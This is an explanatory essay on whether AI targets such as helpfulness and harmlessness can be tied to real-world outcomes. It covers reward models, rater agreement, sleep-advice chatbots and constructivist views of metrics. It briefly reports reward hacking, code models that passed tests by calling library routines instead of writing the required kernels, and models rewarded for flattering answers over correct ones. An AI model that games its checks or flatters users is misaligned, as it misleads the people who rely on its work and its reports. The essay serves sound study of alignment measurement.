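# Whether AI targets such as helpfulness and harmlessness can be anchored to physical reality

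## What does it mean to anchor an AI target to the world?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that build them train them towards targets, which almost always include helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the published documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that every developer described its aims in terms of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

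Truthfulness has a plain connection to the world, since a claim about the boiling point of ethanol is right or wrong whoever reads it. The connection is harder to identify for helpfulness and harmlessness. In training, the helpfulness score usually comes from people who compared answers, or from a model that stands in for them. The score records verdicts, which are judgements of an answer made before its consequences are known. An outcome is what happens to people or the world after somebody uses the answer. A target is anchored when outcomes can show that its score is wrong, whatever the raters think.

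It matters whether helpfulness and harmlessness are anchored in this way. If helpfulness concerns what happens to users, raters can be mistaken about it, and a system may get better at pleasing raters without leaving its users any better off. Raters have nothing to be mistaken about if "helpful" only means what some group has agreed to call helpful.

### How training raises a number

A language model starts as a predictor of the next word, built from a vast quantity of web text. Developers then tune it, often by reinforcement learning: the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and small changes to the model's internal parameters make highly rewarded answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives one version in detail. For each question the model writes 16 answers. If answer *i* has reward *r<sub>i</sub>*,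 the procedure works out how far it stands above or below its group of *G* answers:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes answers with positive values more likely and the rest less likely. It limits the size of each step and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek trained the first model it describes for 10,400 such steps, using 32 questions at a time.

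This arithmetic is the same whether the rewards come from a thermometer, a stopwatch, a human contractor or another language model. Whether a target is anchored to the world therefore depends on what produces the rewards.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees uses a sensor to measure the air temperature and a switch to turn the heating on when the reading falls below 20. This process doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If someone has mounted the sensor above a radiator, the room stays cold, and a second thermometer reveals the fault.

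A program that must pass tests is nearly as simple a case. For competition programming problems, DeepSeek's engineers ran the model's code against prepared test cases and used the result as the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, stresses that a model can exploit flaws in a learned scorer but cannot flatter a program that checks tests. But people write the tests and leave gaps. *TritonRL* (2025), on training models to write low-level code for graphics processors, describes models that passed the tests by calling ready-made library routines instead of writing the custom code the task required. Anyone who inspected the program could show that the score was wrong.

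The same DeepSeek model also received a reward for helpfulness on general questions that no test could settle. To build it, the engineers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of candidate answers, judging each pair four times in shuffled order. They averaged the four judgements, kept only the pairs with a clear gap, and trained a scorer on 66,000 of them. For safety, they trained another scorer on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. Neither reward took into account what later happened to users. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the engineers used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises without the quality it is meant to measure.

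Engineers would use a checkable reward for helpfulness if they had one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, finds that automatic checks suit mathematics and code but do not directly encode helpfulness, safety or tone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an intermediate approach to training, in which a judge model marks each item on a list of weighted criteria as met or unmet. Each item returns a one or a zero, as in a suite of tests, but that score is still the model's judgment of the text.

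### Helpful and harmless in 2021

The current use of "helpful" and "harmless" goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic. They proposed calling an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Chalkidis complains that the field has yet to move past this framework. The group chose the three words because they were "simple and memorable", and defined them twice.

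The definitions in the main text describe how an assistant behaves. A helpful assistant clearly attempts to perform the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as it can, as long as this does no harm. It asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice may be sensitive or consequential. Someone could check most of this from the transcript alone.

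An appendix goes further and defines helpfulness as the assistant always trying to do what is in people's best interests, and harmlessness as it always trying to avoid doing anything that harms them. A transcript can't show what is in a person's best interests, because that depends on what happens afterwards.

However, both versions only require the assistant to try. An assistant could make an honest attempt, give useless advice, and still meet the definition. Read strictly, then, the 2021 wording refers to outcomes only indirectly. Outcomes still matter, because one cannot tell a competent attempt to serve someone's interests from a useless one without some idea of what success would be.

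Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled answer to what success would be. They leave open which ranking of outcomes should count, and list "preferences, idealized preferences, wellbeing, ethical rankings" as candidates. These can differ even for one person, since what she wants may not be what she would want if she knew more, what would make her life go better, or what would be morally best. They also leave open how objective such rankings are, whose rankings matter (users, developers, humanity), and how to combine them. They hope that progress will not require certainty on any of this, and concede that all their criteria are "at least somewhat subjective", though honesty is less so than the others.

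They also warn that training may force choices that implicitly assume an answer. Their own interface is arguably an example. They showed a person two replies and typically asked for the more helpful and honest one, which in practice uses that person's preference where the appendix uses best interests.

### Reference, measurement and training

To say that helpfulness "can" or "cannot" be anchored runs together three questions, and they need not have the same answer.

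- **Reference.** Is there an outcome that the word "helpful" is about? Such an outcome, if it exists, is the word's outcome referent.
- **Measurement.** Can anyone measure that outcome?
- **Training.** Can developers tune a system on the measurement?

If someone takes a job abroad on an assistant's advice, there may well be a fact about whether her life went better for it. The target then refers to something real, but we mostly can't measure it, because nobody can observe the life she would have led at home. Epidemiologists can measure how advice on diet affects heart disease, but the result arrives decades after the advice, too late to tune a model that its makers will replace within the year.

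Developers can tune an AI system to rater preferences whether or not those preferences track anything else, so their success is no evidence about whether "helpfulness" refers to anything beyond those preferences. The lack of an instrument to measure helpfulness also doesn't show that the word refers to nothing, since people had blood pressure long before anyone could measure it.

What a target such as helpfulness refers to may also vary with the request. If someone asks for a limerick and it amuses him, he has probably received all the help he can get, so his verdict on the reply nearly matches the outcome. But if he wants to sleep, the reply alone has not helped him.

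### Readings, reports and verdicts

Evidence about an answer comes in three kinds. A physical reading is an instrument's record, such as hours of sleep from a wrist tracker. A self-report is a person's account of their own state, such as in a diary, questionnaire or conversation. A verdict is a judgement on the answer itself, such as "clear", "safe" or "four out of five".

The phrase "human judgement" covers both self-reports and verdicts, which differ in what the person has observed. A woman who writes in her diary that she woke four times is reporting an outcome she experienced. A rater who gives the advice five stars has seen only the advice, before any outcome, so the rating is at best a forecast. Bad memory, low mood or a wish to please the researchers can distort a diary, but the entry is still about something that happened, and an accurate one can show that the five-star rating was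 a mistake. A target could therefore be anchored through self-reports, without any physical instrument.

The same person can give both a verdict and a self-report. A user gives a verdict when she presses the thumbs-up button after reading a reply, and a self-report if she writes back two weeks later to say how she has slept.

### An answer about insomnia

Suppose a user tells an assistant that for months he has taken an hour to fall asleep and then lain awake at three in the morning. The assistant recommends going to bed only when sleepy, getting up at the same time every day, leaving the bedroom when he can't sleep, and spending less time in bed for a few weeks. These measures are part of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, the first-line treatment for chronic insomnia. Such exchanges are now ordinary. Major technology companies released health assistants linked to medical records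 or wearable devices between late 2025 and early 2026, according to *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*.

The easiest way to score a reply is to have a person or another model judge it. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated sleep advice from the Fitbit records of 1,500 adults. Five medical students rated 90 pieces of the advice, giving an average of 4.99 out of 5 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality. Another language model scored the advice above that of several commercial systems. The study used all the sensor data as input to the model and did not measure whether anybody slept better afterwards, so the safety rating reflects what the students expected of the advice.

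Self-reports come closer to the user's complaint. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, had poor sleepers text with a chatbot for two weeks. Among the 42 people in the analysis, self-rated insomnia severity fell from 17.3 to 9.4 on a 28-point scale, and reported sleep rose from 5.3 to 6.7 hours a night. Satisfaction was high, at 27.3 out of 32, but it measures what people thought of the chatbot rather than how they slept. The evidence that the chatbot improved sleep is weak because there was no control group, the analysis left out 65 of the 107 people who enrolled, and people who join a study when they are sleeping badly often improve anyway. Liu and Liu want to use wrist trackers in their next trial.

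A tracker would not simply settle the matter, because its readings can differ from both patients' reports and laboratory recordings. In *Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia decreases the discrepancy between objective and subjective measures of sleep*, Cudney, Green and colleagues (2025) followed 25 adults through six sessions of the therapy with human clinicians. Self-rated insomnia severity fell from 18.8 to 7.6, out of the clinical range. Sleep time on the wrist tracker also fell, from 414 minutes a night to 379, while the patients' diaries showed a small rise that could be chance. The tracker's figure fell partly because the therapy cuts time in bed. It may also have fallen because a wrist tracker estimates sleep from stillness and can record a person lying awake as asleep, an error that shrinks once patients spend less time lying awake in bed. Cudney and colleagues cite one meta-analysis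 in which sleep time rose by about half an hour on laboratory recordings and fell by about as much on wrist trackers, and another in which the laboratory measures did not change.

A system rewarded for minutes of sleep on the tracker would therefore learn to withhold the advice, while one rewarded for lower reported severity would learn to give it. The patient's report is the better measure for insomnia, because clinicians diagnose it from what patients say about their sleep. The tracker reading would be the better measure for sleep apnoea, because breathing repeatedly stops during the night, often without the sleeper knowing.

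*Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025), by Xingbo Wang and colleagues, describes a small-scale trial of such a reward. Its sleep chatbot, HealthGuru, has a component that picks an activity such as walking, yoga or reading to suit the hour and the weather. The next sleep score from the user's ring is the reward, which influences later picks. This resembles, on a much smaller scale, what the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed for AI in general. The reward affected only the choice of activity. Standard OpenAI models wrote the replies, and they could use the ring's data about the user's sleep, heart rate and exercise but were not retrained on the sleep score.

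Sixteen people used HealthGuru and a plainer chatbot for 20 days each, and the study collected all three kinds of evidence. The ring recorded 22 more minutes of sleep a night with HealthGuru, but the sleep score, which the component was built to raise, showed no statistically significant change. The paper prints identical test statistics for sleep time and physical activity, which may be an error, so the 22-minute figure deserves some caution. Users reported more improvement in their sleep with HealthGuru. Three experts who read 12 of the conversations found the advice broadly sound but generic in places. One participant said the ring's score did not match how the night had felt.

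Harmlessness divides the same way. Liu and Liu left advice to spend less time in bed out of their chatbot for safety reasons, although it is a key part of the therapy. That was a verdict, and a reasonable one for a program that texts strangers. Cudney and colleagues report that clinicians gave the advice, with a minimum of six hours in bed, and that self-rated fatigue fell over the course of treatment. But professionals supervised those patients, and 25 people are far too few to reveal a rare harm such as a driving accident.

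## What do today's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness record?

During training, a reward model scores answers in place of human raters. Developers fit it to a limited number of the raters' verdicts, because training needs scores for far more answers than people can read.

### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the scoring model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors from a team of about 40 ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a winner and a loser. The engineers then took a language model, removed the layer that predicts the next word, and trained it to give each answer a single number, so that the winner in each pair tended to score higher than the loser.

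The rule for fitting is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden quality. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, write the probability that a rater prefers answer *y*<sub>1</sub> to answer *y*<sub>0</sub>, given the prompt *x*, in terms of their scores *r*:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to a reply that recommends getting up at the same time every day and a score of 1 to a reply that recommends herbal tea. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e<sup>−1</sup>) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of raters would choose the first reply. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal, 88% for a difference of 2, and 95% for a difference of 3.

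Fitting adjusts the scores to make the average penalty over many raters as low as possible. If a rater chooses the fixed getting-up time, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses the tea, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The average is lowest when the predicted share matches the real one, so if 73 raters in 100 pick the getting-up time, the difference between the two replies' scores settles at about 1.

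Adding 10 to both scores gives 12 and 11. The difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%, so no comparison could show which pair of numbers is right. The scale has no natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, and they set the average score of answers written by their own contractors to 0. Their raters compared only answers to the same prompt, so the scores would fit the data equally well if 10 were added to the score of every answer about insomnia and nothing to the score of any limerick.

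A positive score therefore doesn't mean an answer helps. If both replies would leave the user sleeping worse, one still scores higher. The gap between two scores reflects how lopsided the vote is, not how much is at stake. A spelling mistake that puts off 95% of raters produces a gap of about 3, while advice that would give someone an extra hour of sleep but divides raters evenly produces a gap of 0.

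The scores can predict raters' votes well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness data predicted very nearly how often raters would prefer one response to another. They also note that such scores are "not directly meaningful" on their own, and they report comparisons between systems as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A difference of one point in reward equals about 174 Elo points.

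### How raters judged harm in 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The first batch contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. At one point, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

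The group wrote that it did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and it mostly let the crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. When workers picked the more harmful reply to a request for help robbing a bank, no robbery had taken place, so they were judging the text and guessing how it might be used. The helpfulness and harmlessness judgments also conflicted. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, because the reply that is more helpful to a would-be robber is usually also more harmful.

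Ouyang and colleagues first asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They instead asked whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it contained sexual or violent content. These questions were easier to answer because contractors could judge the text alone, without considering outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues were nonetheless explicit that harm mostly depends on how people use an output in the real world.

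### Rubrics, classifiers and judge models

Developers have since moved much of this work from people to models. Chalkidis found that alignment increasingly relies on data that models generate by writing or comparing answers according to stated objectives. Besides judge models, developers use rubrics (written lists of criteria) and policy classifiers, which sort text into fixed classes, as DeepSeek's safety scorer did.

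Anthropic's training uses a long document it calls a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the document's principles to critique and revise its own responses, so that training doesn't rely solely on human feedback. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that the company also uses the January 2026 edition to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. An earlier edition was a list of short principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account that the model drew only one of these principles each time it compared two answers. Which answer won could therefore depend on which principle the model drew.

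A rubric makes some parts of the verdict easier to check. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a reward dataset for legal questions, in which judge models rate whether an answer is correct, complete and faithful to the documents retrieved for it. Anyone can check a faithfulness rating against the documents. Completeness is harder to check because it depends on what the person asking needs to know.

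Harm is harder to write down as a criterion, because the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before them. *Position* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a post promoting militaristic aggression, is refused, and then asks for one encouraging people to build a strong national defence. The second request looks innocent on its own, so a classifier that reads one message at a time can't tell whether it follows a refusal.

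### How often raters agree

Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs and found about 63% agreement, which they called poor. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, who had screened and trained their contractors, reported 72.6% agreement among them and 77.3% among a second group who had produced no training data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 1 means that a population splits about 73 to 27 on a pair. Two raters drawn at random from that population would agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), so we would expect agreement in the low sixties where a typical score gap is about 1.

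Later figures for agreement are somewhat higher between people and much higher between models. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 samples. Humans and models agreed at about the same rate, with a best case of 90.33%, and models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, though. Buyl and colleagues point out that algorithmic judges are less diverse than people. Models may therefore agree because they make the same mistakes.

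Raw percentages can also overstate agreement between judges. In the legal dataset, four judge models agreed on faithfulness 84.3% of the time, but 86% of the answers carried the label "fully supported". Judges who assigned that label at random, at the same rate, would agree on roughly three answers in four. The statistic kappa measures how far observed agreement goes from chance toward perfect agreement, which here is only about two fifths of the way.

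People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With a sample this small, the true overall rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" pairs.

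That kind of filtering is common. Bai and colleagues also left out the weakest preferences, and *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, dropped pairs on which three annotators gave three different verdicts. Such filtering gives a cleaner signal for training, but the dataset shows more agreement than the raters did.

### Error, forecast or difference of values

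Some disagreement is plain error. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Their reward models gave a much higher score to a confident account of American presidential elections with the wrong number of electors than to an honest "I don't know". Better instructions can remove some of these errors. *Multimodal RewardBench* reports that the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75% when annotators were told to concentrate on major mistakes and omissions.

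Other disagreements remain even when annotators read carefully. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the example of some annotators favouring strict refusals while others favour redirecting the user towards something helpful. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings for each answer to open-ended questions, where most datasets have about three, and found that for some pairs of answers the ratings were spread almost evenly from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. It would be odd to call half of those raters mistaken. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) concludes that some preferences remain "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even with structured instructions, and reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format.

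Buyl and colleagues tried to separate the cases by measurement. They took 21 principles from an earlier public exercise in writing chatbot rules and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decide which of two answers each principle favoured. The pairs of answers came from Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar public dataset. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, where a rater has to decide which principle matters more. In the other pairs, the principles either agreed or favoured neither answer. When they agreed, human raters still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

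Buyl and colleagues call those choices arbitrary, though they concede that many principles are too vague to apply without some discretion. The figures are better read as an upper estimate of carelessness, since GPT-4o may have misjudged a principle or the rater may have cared about something missing from the list.

Raters can also disagree because they make different forecasts, and this source of disagreement matters more for anchoring. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply sends her to a doctor, and another tells her to relax and get enough sleep. Raters who prefer the first reply may value health above peace of mind, or they may expect the tiredness to be a sign of illness. Two raters with identical values can therefore disagree if only one expects illness. Rereading the replies won't settle that disagreement, but following up patients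 like her could.

A preference score doesn't distinguish between these cases. A predicted share of 73% can mean that every rater leaned weakly the same way, that 73% firmly held one view and the rest firmly held the opposite, or that a quarter of the raters weren't paying attention.

### What the developers now say they mean

The written definitions have moved closer to outcomes since the 2021 wording, which asked an assistant to try. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". The model should consider what a person is asking for, the goal behind the request, the unstated standards an answer should meet, the person's right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing, including their "long-term flourishing". Reliance on the model is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This may be true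 of someone who wants code without learning how to write it, but may not be if they have said they want to improve.

The account of harm also refers mostly to events. It covers physical, psychological, financial and societal harm to users, third parties, non-human beings and the world, and separately harm to Anthropic's reputation, finances or legal position. The model should consider how likely, severe and reversible a potential harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether the information is freely available anyway. It should also consider consent, responsibility and the vulnerability of those involved. Anthropic suggests that the model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. For example, most people who ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas are curious or want to stay safe, so the model can tell them what not to mix.

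A forecast of these outcomes could be wrong, since someone could in principle find out what the thousand people did with the answer. But the model has to estimate this before replying, and a judge that ranks the reply by the constitution also has to estimate it. The score is therefore still a verdict, even though the definition it is based on refers to outcomes.

OpenAI's comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), opens with goals and trade-offs and then gives the model direct instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the company's goals as empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm to users or others, and keeping its licence to operate. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that aim on their own judgement. It wants them to follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people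 would dislike the result.

OpenAI says that the meaning of "helpful and safe" depends on context and is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". The last phrase could mean that no correct answer exists, or only that people won't agree on one, and OpenAI doesn't say which.

The news site Storyboard18 quotes Anthropic's constitution as "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in whether the model knows how to be ethical in a specific context. Anthropic also writes that operators and users supply context for an answer but don't change the norms for judging it, and that parts of its current thinking may later look "deeply wrong in retrospect". The word "wrong" fits better with the view that there is something to be wrong about, but Anthropic could equally mean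 that it may come to disagree with its current views.

These documents emphasize users' later welfare, but the scores don't measure it. OpenAI commits to optimizing responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But the evaluation suite it released in March 2026 measures how far models comply with the Model Spec across a set of written scenarios. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. A reply that sets out the plan complies, and a reply that first asks the user to justify the venture ethically is a violation. OpenAI bases this rule chiefly on intellectual freedom, but the score depends on whether the reply follows the rule and would be the same whatever the tobacco company went on to sell. Anthropic wants people to come away from Claude feeling better off. Its guidance on wellbeing describes what the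 model should care about but doesn't set out a way to check with those people afterwards.

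## Are all such metrics agreements?

Anthropic's first raters interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and OpenAI describes its decisions about such words as value-laden. Some historians, sociologists and AI researchers think value-laden measurement in general works this way. Constructivism about metrics is the view that a value-laden metric measures only what some group has agreed to count.

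The view that all such metrics are agreements has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that people choose what to count. Liu and Liu, for example, scored their sleep chatbot by self-rated insomnia severity, but they could have used minutes on a wrist tracker. Hardly anyone would deny the weak form, and it leaves room for anchoring, because people can still make errors in measuring what they chose. The strong form is that nothing beyond the choice makes a score right or wrong, which rules out anchoring.

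### French statisticians and their categories

In *The Economics of Convention and Statistics*, Desrosières (2011) describes how statisticians at INSEE, the French national statistics office where he worked, began studying the history of their own tools. Statisticians had regarded the official categories for French industry as neutral and objective until 1971, when Bernard Guibert, Jean Laganier and Michel Volle traced them back to the 18th century. Statisticians had first grouped industries by their basic materials, then by production technique, and later by the product's use. Grouping by material puts a harness maker with shoemakers, since both work leather, while grouping by use puts him with cartwrights.

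The occupational categories were also untidy. Jean Porte had drawn them up in the early 1950s, and census officials had relied on them ever since. When INSEE revised them in the early 1980s, researchers found that Porte had mixed two methods, sorting some people by general criteria and others by their resemblance to typical cases. Marxist theorists and neoclassical economists both complained because each wanted a single underlying criterion.

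Desrosières also describes a circularity, which is a bigger problem than untidiness. Bénédicte Reynaud found that when French employers and unions negotiated collective agreements, they selected some features of work and ignored others. Pay surveys then used categories taken from the agreements. Analysts who used the surveys "rediscovered" the management models behind the agreements and could mistake this for independent confirmation.

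AI evaluation can be circular in the same way. A developer writes principles, rewards answers that follow them, and then tests the model on whether it follows them. A high score shows that the training worked, but this test can't detect bad principles.

In a later article, *Est-il bon, est-il méchant?* (2012), Desrosières denied that measurement can be isolated as a step independent of conventions and of how people use the numbers. Theodore Porter, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes a similar claim in a summary of his own work. He writes that effective quantification always involves administration as well as discovery. He sees quantitative objectivity as a kind of standardization, which uses rules to restrain personal judgement. In that sense, a guideline that gets 40 contractors to give the same answer makes their ratings more objective, even if the answer is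 wrong.

Porter, however, holds the weak thesis rather than the strong one, and adds an account of how much work the choosing involves. *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, a 1997 review of his work in Christianity Today, quotes a passage he called a "declaration of faith". In it he supposes, for the sake of argument, that science can yield true knowledge of things in the world, and insists only that it must do so through social processes. What can be seen in nature or made to happen in a laboratory sets limits, "though not absolutely".

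### Helpfulness as good manners

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the strong thesis. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, stress that they speak for themselves. The paper argues that developers should aim for appropriate behaviour rather than for alignment with some hidden set of shared values. For example, swearing may be appropriate for a comedy-writing assistant but not for a kindergarten assistant. On this theory, whether a behaviour *x* is appropriate in a given context depends on how people in that society treat *x* and those who do it: "If people stopped treating x as inappropriate, it would cease to be so."

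On this account, a norm exists when a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages some behaviour. People keep such patterns going because of precedent. No individual can change a norm, though everyone together could. Norms are arbitrary in that people could have settled on others, but they may still matter a great deal to those who hold them. Leibo and colleagues mention religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than change the number of fingers with which they made the sign of the cross.

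They compare appropriateness to the meaning of words, and cite the philosopher John Searle, known for his account of facts that exist by collective acceptance. The standard example is a banknote, which is money because people accept it as money. No chemical analysis of the paper could show that they were all mistaken.

Helpfulness is a matter of agreement if it is a kind of good manners, the conduct that people expect from an assistant. Asking whether everyone was wrong about what counts as helpful would then make no more sense than asking whether a whole country was wrong to shake hands with the right hand.

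*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) extends the account to facts, including the outcome data that might be used to correct the score. It holds that a community's epistemic norms, its rules about what counts as evidence and what justifies a belief, are as culturally contingent as any other norms. If so, a community that corrects its helpfulness scores with sleep records is only using one of its conventions to overrule another. This is the strongest form of constructivism, because it leaves no standard independent of agreement for checking an agreement.

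*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) reaches a more limited conclusion. It argues that "alignment" works as what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word without a fixed referent that different groups can rally around because each fills it with its own meaning. The paper argues that this vagueness can last only until somebody has to build a dataset and must choose whose values to use.

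The designers of the dataset also decide whether a rater can be wrong. Kirk and colleagues distinguish a prescriptive approach, in which raters apply one detailed definition and any disagreement is noise, from a descriptive approach, in which raters use their own definitions and disagreement is a finding. The designers' control over what counts as an error seems to favour the strong thesis, but "alignment" could lack a single referent across all speakers and still have one when a particular speaker uses it. "The capital" refers to different cities in Paris and in Rome, and people in either place can still be wrong about its population.

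In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues criticise the three goals of Askell and colleagues. They object that developers avoid defining the words, and that paid raters have reason to guess what their mostly American or Western employers want. As a result, they argue, the values a model absorbs are "at best somewhat representative of what some people thought at one particular time". They also deny that any uncontroversial set of universal values is detailed enough to train on.

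However, the criticism by Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues assumes that helpfulness and harmlessness are more than agreements. They cite evidence that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical, and that both people and reward models have preferred flattering answers to correct ones. They conclude that training on such preferences sacrifices truth for "the appearance of helpfulness and harmlessness". If "helpful" meant only what raters endorse, appearing helpful to raters would be the same as being helpful. They also complain that raters judge examples of harm out of context, and so can miss the many harms that arise from the way people and institutions use a system.

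### Could everyone be wrong?

The main reply to the strong thesis is that agreeing on what a word means doesn't settle every case it applies to. Once a group has fixed a term's meaning, one can ask whether the whole group could be wrong about a particular case, and what would show it. If they could be, something beyond their agreement makes the score right or wrong.

Even with money, everyone can agree about a particular case and be wrong. If a forger makes a note so good that every shopkeeper and bank clerk accepts it, the note is still a forgery. Collective acceptance created the rule for banknotes, but whether a note satisfies that rule depends on where it was printed.

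Replacing "inappropriate" with "harmful" in the sentence from Leibo and colleagues makes it false in most cases, because most harmful things would still be harmful if people stopped treating them that way. Smoking in railway carriages was once appropriate by their definition, but it still damaged people's lungs. They write that societies once considered slavery appropriate, and they warn against equating "appropriate" with "morally good". Slavery harmed the people who were enslaved, whatever slaveholders agreed among themselves. A theory of appropriateness therefore can't simply stand in for a theory of harm.

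A metric must pass the test to be anchored, but passing is not enough, because the evidence that exposes an error may not be an outcome. For example, the four judge models in the legal dataset could all rate an answer as faithful to its documents while overlooking the same contradictory sentence. The documents would show that the models were wrong, but not whether the answer helped the person who asked.

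Constructivism about metrics also differs from constructivism in ethics. Ethical constructivists typically hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, such as full information or fair bargaining. Every actual person could therefore be wrong, since actual people may not meet those conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related idea in 2004, "coherent extrapolated volition", as a goal for powerful AI systems. It is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues reject it because it treats lasting moral disagreement as a mistake to clear up. The weak and strong theses concern actual agreements and what scores measure, not what makes an act right, so someone who believes moral facts exist independently of human minds can still think that a star rating records only the raters' customs.

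### The argument from disagreement

People disagree about what is helpful or fair, and Leibo and colleagues argue that some disagreements would persist even if people had more education, information and time to think. Christians believe that each person has a soul, and Buddhists deny it. Some people think a fair share is an equal one, and others think shares should depend on need, effort or rank. If evidence can't settle such disagreements, perhaps there is no fact for people to agree on.

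The example of the soul gives this argument little support, because two traditions can disagree for centuries about whether something exists without making its existence a matter of convention. Another example in the group's 2024 paper, the question of who won the 2020 American presidential election, is even more awkward for the argument. The presidency is as conventional as money, but Joe Biden won more electoral votes, and that remains true even though some groups still dispute the result.

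Fairness is a better example. Two people may know everything about a cake, including who baked it, who is hungry and who is on a diet, and still disagree about how to divide it fairly, and no further fact would show that either was mistaken.

Leibo and colleagues reject a general line between fact and opinion, but they still separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. Disagreements about helpfulness include both kinds, as in Buyl and colleagues' example of the tired user. The argument from disagreement supports the strong thesis only for the disagreement that would remain if everyone had the relevant information. We can't tell from existing ratings how much would remain, because raters almost never learn what happened to the user.

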